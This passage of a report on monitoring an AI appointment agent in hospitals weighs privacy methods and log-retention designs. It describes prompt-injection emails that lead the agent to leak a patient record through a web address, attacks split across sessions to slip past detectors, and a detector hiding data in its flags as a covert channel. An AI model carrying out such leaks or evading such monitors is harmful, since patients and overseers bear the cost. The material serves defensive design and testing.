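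Urania protects each conversation separately, so its guarantee is weaker for a person with several. For someone with ten conversations in the data, the limit rises from ε to 10ε, for example from 1 to 10. Protecting all of one user's conversations together would not solve this for the clinic, because its users are clerks and a patient such as Tom Hale may appear in several clerks' sessions. The hospital would have to count the sessions in which each patient appears and add enough noise to hide all of them.

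Google is also combining differential privacy with secure hardware. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the text inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and only noisy totals leave it. This protects the original text as well as the published result, whereas Urania's guarantee covers only the result.

### Why these statistics hide a single abuser

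Differential privacy protects an abuser's session in the same way as Tom Hale's. Suppose a program raises an alarm in 0.1% of months with no abuse. By the definition above, and ignoring δ, one abusive session can raise the chance of an alarm to at most

e¹ × 0.1% ≈ 0.27%

when ε is 1. No improvement to the detector can get around this limit. To catch the session 90% of the time with the same rate of false alarms, e^ε would have to be at least 900, which means an ε of about 6.8. At that value, the statistics would no longer hide Tom Hale well either.

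Abuse that produces many sessions is easier to find because each session loosens the limit on detection. With ε = 1, the statistics could in principle detect a seven-session campaign 90% of the time, though a real program would probably need more sessions.

Minimum cluster sizes have a similar effect. If the clinic requires 50 sessions per cluster, a leak in 1% of its 6,000 monthly sessions produces 60 cases and could appear, but a leak in 0.5% produces only 30, too few to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. The hospital can use aggregate analysis to learn that its agent has a recurring problem, but it needs software that examines individual sessions to find the night when someone stole 900 records.

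### Opening records only after several matches

Threshold disclosure keeps records encrypted until an account has a set number of matches. Apple announced the best-known design in August 2021, to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to its iCloud service. It was to work as follows:

1. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo and compares it, in encrypted form, with fingerprints of known abuse images. Neither the phone nor Apple learns whether a single photo matches.
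2. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted voucher. If the photo matches, the voucher gives Apple one share of a key.
3. When an account has about 30 matches, Apple can combine the shares into the key and open the vouchers for the matching photos. A person checks them before Apple reports the account.

With a threshold of two, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on that line. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the key is 7, and two shares might be (1, 10) and (2, 13). One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it can cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. A threshold of three uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and so on.

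Apple estimated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. Critics objected mainly that a government could demand that Apple add political images to the list, and that users couldn't detect this because they could see only encrypted fingerprints. Many also objected to a phone searching its owner's photos on behalf of someone else. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and produced unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

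The clinic could combine the method with its rule of reviewing an account after three flags. Each flag would release one share, and three shares would unlock the flagged sessions. The cryptography would then prevent a curious analyst from ignoring the rule and reading the sessions earlier.

But the threshold only guarantees that there were three flags, not that there was any abuse. It would still unlock the pharmacist's sessions and miss a thief who acts only once. An agent's detector also makes more mistakes than Apple's system did, because it has to classify new text rather than match copies of known images. If the detector flags emails containing hidden instructions whether or not the agent follows them, an outsider could unlock Dana Reyes's sessions by sending three such emails.

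Some program must also read the text to decide whether to release a share. If that program runs on the customer's computers, a dishonest customer could disable it. If it runs at the provider, it needs secure hardware to keep the provider's staff from reading the text.

### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. As a simplified example, suppose a hospital wants a supplier to add two counts, 5 and 3, without seeing them. The hospital hides the counts by adding the secret numbers 417 and 268, and sends the supplier 422 and 271. The supplier returns their sum, 693. The hospital subtracts 685, the sum of its secret numbers, and gets 8. Real schemes are far more complicated, but they also allow multiplication, so in principle any detector could run on encrypted text.

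The guarantee doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer or a locked building. The obstacle is speed, because a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token and encryption makes each one much slower.

A related method divides the data among several servers, none of which can read it alone. PUMA, a research system of this kind from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion parameters, after a prompt of only a few tokens. Session 8831 contains 5,200 tokens. Newer systems may be much faster, but they would need to improve enormously to check every session in the clinic. The method is more practical for small tasks, such as counting the records opened or comparing a web address with a list of forbidden ones.

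With homomorphic encryption, the result is also encrypted, and normally only the owner of the data can read it. This suits a hospital that wants an outside supplier to check its logs, but not a provider that suspects its customer. A customer such as Larkfield Data could decrypt the word "attack" and report that the check had found nothing.

### What a flag reveals and who decides what to look for

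All these systems must release some information to be useful. An alert about "possible poisoning" reveals to the provider roughly what the pharmacist was asking about, even if nobody can read the questions. The alert may also be wrong, as most are when abuse is rare, yet the account can remain under suspicion for years.

A dishonest detector could also use its flags as a covert channel. A flag with eight categories and four levels of severity can convey up to five bits, and three are enough to identify which of eight departments is treating Tom Hale. The flag's timing could convey more. The hospital can limit this by restricting each flag to "yes" or "no" and releasing all flags at a fixed hour, but the provider would then know less about which cases are urgent. Under Private Safety Processing, for instance, OpenAI receives both a category and a severity.

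The hospital also has to ask who chose what the detector looks for. Urania can report only what its keywords can express. Anthropic found that Clio sometimes exaggerated harm, partly because its instructions slightly favoured descriptions of harmful behaviour. If researchers ask the model for a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each. Anthropic therefore advises them to include an answer such as "nothing notable".

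A search can also be wrong to run even when it is accurate. Suppose a manager adds "complaints about the hospital" to the detector's categories. The TEE would still protect the text, and the attestation would correctly identify the new program. But Ruth Hale, who wrote an angry email about a cancelled appointment, would not know that the detector was now searching for people who complain about the hospital.

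Publishing the detector would let patients and staff see what it searches for, but it would also show Larkfield what to avoid. The hospital could instead have an independent examiner inspect the detector in confidence, then publish its measurement and a plain list of its categories. If the manager later added a category, the measurement would change, and the hospital's key service could withhold all traces until the examiner approved the new version.

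## A worked design for one agent

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a hospital group runs the appointment agent in 100 clinics, where about 1,000 clerks use it for 20,000 sessions a day. A detector checks each session while it runs and flags 0.1% of sessions, or 20 a day. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, and most flags are false because abuse is rare. The hospital group holds the records, and the model provider keeps no copy.

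The security team is choosing between three designs:

- The long log keeps the full content of every session for 180 days.
- The short log keeps the same content for 30 days.
- The buffered log keeps metadata for 180 days, including a coded patient number. It also holds the content of every session in encrypted form for 48 hours. If the detector flags a session, its content stays for 30 days.

| | Long log | Short log | Buffered log |
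|---|---|---|---|
| Records held | 3.6 million full traces | 600,000 full traces | 3.6 million metadata records, 40,000 encrypted traces, 600 flagged traces |
| Leaks it can reveal | Private facts in tool arguments, messages and web requests; choices that match a secret; patterns over six months | The same, with patterns over one month | The same leaks within a session, if a flag arrives within 48 hours; odd timing, volume or destinations over six months |
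| Who can read what | Reviewers, with approval, any session from the past 180 days | Reviewers, with approval, any session from the past 30 days | Analysts the metadata; reviewers the flagged sessions; nobody the buffer, unless two people release a key |
| Review of flags | 3 hours 20 minutes a day | The same | The same |
| What a thief gets | Six months of diagnoses and emails | One month of them | Six months of metadata and 600 readable traces, plus 40,000 more if the thief also gets the keys |
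| Exposure score | 72 million | 12 million | 4.4 million |

The scores weight a full trace at 20 and a metadata record at 1. If the right weight for a metadata record were above about 3, the buffered log would score worse than the short log, because the buffered log holds many more of these records. The team should therefore leave revealing tool names out of its metadata.

If the agent counted as high-risk under the AI Act, 180 days would be slightly less than the six-month minimum, so the team would need to keep the metadata for 184 days to be safe.

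OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive text separately, as the buffered log does, but its conventions did not yet define how a log entry should refer to that text. The team would have to build that link itself and check that it still works when a reviewer needs it.

### A patient's record in a web request

An outsider sends a clinic an email containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them and copies Tom Hale's record into a web address on the outsider's server. If the detector flags the session immediately, all three designs keep the complete trace, including the email.

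The designs differ if the detector misses the leak and the hospital learns of it later. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the cases the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities. These were intrusions into company networks, so leaks through agents may take more or less time to discover.

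| When the hospital learns of the leak | Long log | Short log | Buffered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, from a flag | Complete trace | Complete trace | Complete trace |
| After 14 days | Complete trace | Complete trace | Metadata |
| After 122 days | Complete trace | Nothing | Metadata |

The metadata could still show that session 8831 opened Hale's record and, 11 seconds later, sent six kilobytes to a site that no other session had contacted. The hospital could then warn Hale, though it couldn't tell him which parts of his record had leaked. The email may still be in the clinic's mailbox, and the time of the session would help an investigator find it.

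The team can also use the metadata to find such leaks before the buffer empties. A daily check for destinations that no earlier session had contacted would flag session 8831 within 24 hours. It would not catch a leak through a service that earlier sessions had used, as in EchoLeak.

Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days, because some intruders stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. But he mainly means the records of network devices, applications and administrators, so his advice supports keeping the metadata for a long time more than it supports keeping Ruth Hale's emails.

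### A fraud spread over three weeks

In the second incident, a clerk named Paul Venn prepares to send patients fake bills. In the first week, he asks the agent for the wording of the hospital's standard letters. In the second week, he asks for a list of patients with private appointments next month, and in the third, for a polite reminder about an unpaid fee. He combines the results at home. The detector flags none of these requests because other clerks make each of them every week, and Venn's number of sessions is normal.

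The buffered log misses this fraud because the system has deleted the content of Venn's earlier requests by the time he asks for the reminder, and the metadata shows only ordinary tools being used at the usual times.

The long and short logs hold all three requests, although the short log starts to lose them about nine days after the last one. But someone has to find these three ordinary requests among the 420,000 sessions from those three weeks.

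Giving a language model the whole log may not be enough to catch an attack spread across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested software that joined all the prompts from many sessions and asked a model to look for an attack. The share of attacks it found was about half as large when no single session revealed them as in an easier test, even though the text fitted comfortably within the model's limit. The share fell much less for a version that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments. The evidence is limited, because each test had 54 scenarios and all the models were Claude models.

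In the hospital, the text from three weeks of Venn's sessions might not fit into a model's input all at once. If he runs 20 sessions a day, each as long as session 8831, the total is about 2.2 million tokens, and many current models accept about one million at a time.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a method that needs much less stored text. Experts first list the parts of each kind of attack, such as a fake login page and an email that links to it. After each session, a model reads the agent's output and answers yes or no for each part. The system adds each part with a new "yes" to the account's list and flags the account when the list has enough parts of one attack.

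To test the method, the researchers split two harmful projects, including a password-stealing kit, into separate sessions. Across nine models, the attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time when each part had its own session and 18.7% when one request contained everything. The researchers then compared three detectors. Their published rates imply a test with 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, and the numbers below are based on those totals.

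| What the detector uses | Attacks found | Harmless histories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from the account | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet's yes-or-no answers | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

The hospital could add such answers to the buffered log, since 48 hours is long enough for a model to read each session once. For Venn, the list might contain "hospital letter", "list of patients" and "request for payment". The answers would take up little space and reveal far less than the text.

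This would only partly repair the design. An honest billing clerk might collect all three parts in a month. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, because its harmless histories were public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. Even at the experiment's rate, the system would wrongly flag about 36 of the 1,000 clerks. A reviewer could not clear them by reading the sessions, because the text would be gone. The hospital could keep a flagged clerk's content from then on. That might catch Venn's next attempt, but it would also put honest clerks under closer surveillance.

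Magnet also counts each part only once, so if Venn looked up one neighbour's diagnosis every day, lookups after the first would add nothing to his list. And the experts have to think of an attack in advance. If the hospital first hears of fake bills in June, it can add them to the list of attacks, but it can't reread sessions from March.

A hospital that considers this kind of fraud a serious threat could keep more text for the riskiest tasks. If 2% of sessions produced a list of patients or a request for payment, keeping those sessions for 30 days would require storing 12,000 traces, a fiftieth of what the short log holds. The hospital could then still read the list and the reminder, but not the request for the letter's wording.

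### Someone watching the network

In the third incident, an outsider on a clinic's Wi-Fi copies the encrypted traffic and uses packet sizes to guess which department is treating Tom Hale. None of the three designs detects this. There is no sign of the outsider in the long log's 3.6 million traces or in the buffered log's metadata.

The team should therefore not use this threat as a reason to keep content, and should rely on padding and on turning off streaming where it can. If it tests those defences on equal numbers of invented patients from eight departments, a classifier guessing each patient's department should be right little more than 12.5% of the time, the rate for random guessing.

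### Ten times more false flags

The estimate of 20 flags a day may be far too low. If the detector produced ten times as many false flags, the total would rise to about 200.

| | 20 flags a day | 200 flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review time at ten minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes a day | 33 hours 20 minutes a day |
| Sessions that staff read in 30 days | 600 | 6,000 |
| Content in the buffered log, flagged or not | About 40,600 traces | About 45,600 traces |
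| Exposure score of the buffered log | 4.4 million | 4.5 million |

The amount of stored data hardly changes, and the buffered log still holds far less content than the others. The workload changes most, rising from less than half of one person's day to the full day of more than four people. Reviewers would also read ten times as many conversations. If six people appear in each session, as in session 8831, reviewers would see information about up to 1,200 people a day instead of 120.

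If the hospital hires no more reviewers, 180 flags a day go unread. The system deletes their content from the buffered log after 30 days, so a real attack that the detector caught would have only about a one-in-ten chance of reaching a reviewer. The long log would keep the unread sessions longer, but after 180 days the same reviewers would have a backlog of 32,400 flags.

A quick first look at each flag would help more than longer storage. If a reviewer could dismiss nine in ten flags after one minute, using only the metadata and the reason for the flag, the day's work would fall to 6 hours 40 minutes, and reviewers would open the text of only 20 sessions. The team should measure the flag rate in a trial before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

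On these assumptions, the buffered log is the best starting point for an appointment agent. It keeps full evidence of leaks that the detector or the daily check catches quickly, and some evidence of leaks that surface months later. The hospital has to accept that it will probably miss someone like Venn.

### Tests before launch

A design that looks sound can still fail once the hospital installs it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, found that each existing benchmark tests only one place where data can leak, such as a database or a tool. The hospital therefore has to test its own system from end to end, which it can do with invented patients.

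| Test | What the team does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker data | Gives invented patients unusual details, then runs ordinary tasks and prompt injections | No detail goes anywhere the task doesn't require |
| Deletion check | Creates sessions just before and just after each deadline, then searches every store and backup | Expired text is gone, while sessions under a legal hold remain |
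| Access drill | Has a reviewer request a flagged session, then request another with a false flag number | The reviewer sees only the approved fields, the system refuses the false request, and the access log shows both |
| Search for secrets | Gives the agent fake passwords and keys, makes some tool calls fail, then searches the logs | No log contains a fake password or key |

In *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, Kota (2026) advises checking answers, generated links and tool calls for the marker. Tool calls are easy to leave out. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) uses fake credentials to catch agents that leak them, but does not cover credentials in the structured arguments of a tool call. If the clinic uses more than one agent, it should also search the agents' internal messages. In the healthcare scenarios that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested,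 62% of runs had a clean final output but leaked data internally.

A marker should be more than a string of random letters, because agents mostly leak facts in their own words. The team could give an invented patient memorable details, such as an allergy to lanolin and a job as a beekeeper, and have a model or a person look for them in any wording.

After 300 clean runs, the hospital group could still have nearly 200 leaks a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent leaks less than once a day would take about 60,000 clean runs. A smaller test can still catch common faults.

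To check deletion without waiting 180 days for the metadata to disappear, the team can set a test system's clock forward. It should also save a copy of the encrypted buffer and try to open it after the system has destroyed the key. Kota cites a US case against Everalbum, a photo app that allegedly kept users' pictures after they had deactivated their accounts. The final order covered both the pictures and the models the company had built from them. The hospital should likewise look for reviewers' notes, search indexes and any detector it has trained on old sessions.

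The team should run the access drill on a Friday evening. If a flag arrives at 18:00 and the person who approves access returns at 09:00 on Monday, the buffer will have expired during the 63-hour gap. The system must save a flagged session automatically, without waiting for approval to read it. A phone call about an unflagged session is harder to handle, because someone has to be on duty to save the text by hand.

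Debug messages are a good place to start looking for secrets. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. It found problems in 520 of them, and debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Agent software often gives the model whatever a program prints, so a password in a debug message can end up in the prompt and in any log that stores prompts.

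Searching for text that looks like a password works less well. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a search of another marketplace that flagged 2,511 skills for possibly printing credentials. Automatic rules identified only 22 actual leaks. A sample of 100 flagged skills that the rules couldn't classify contained six more, which suggests about 125 leaks among all the unclassified skills. Fake keys avoid much of this uncertainty because the team knows exactly what to search for, including encoded versions. The team should still run a general search in case a real key is in the test system, and cancel any it finds.

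Kota cites surveys in which 42 to 52% of companies that test their AI systems before launch had, in the past year, released a system that passed the tests and later failed. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, a tool, an access rule or the logging software. Kota recommends recording for each test which versions it covered, who must fix a failure and which changes require a new run.
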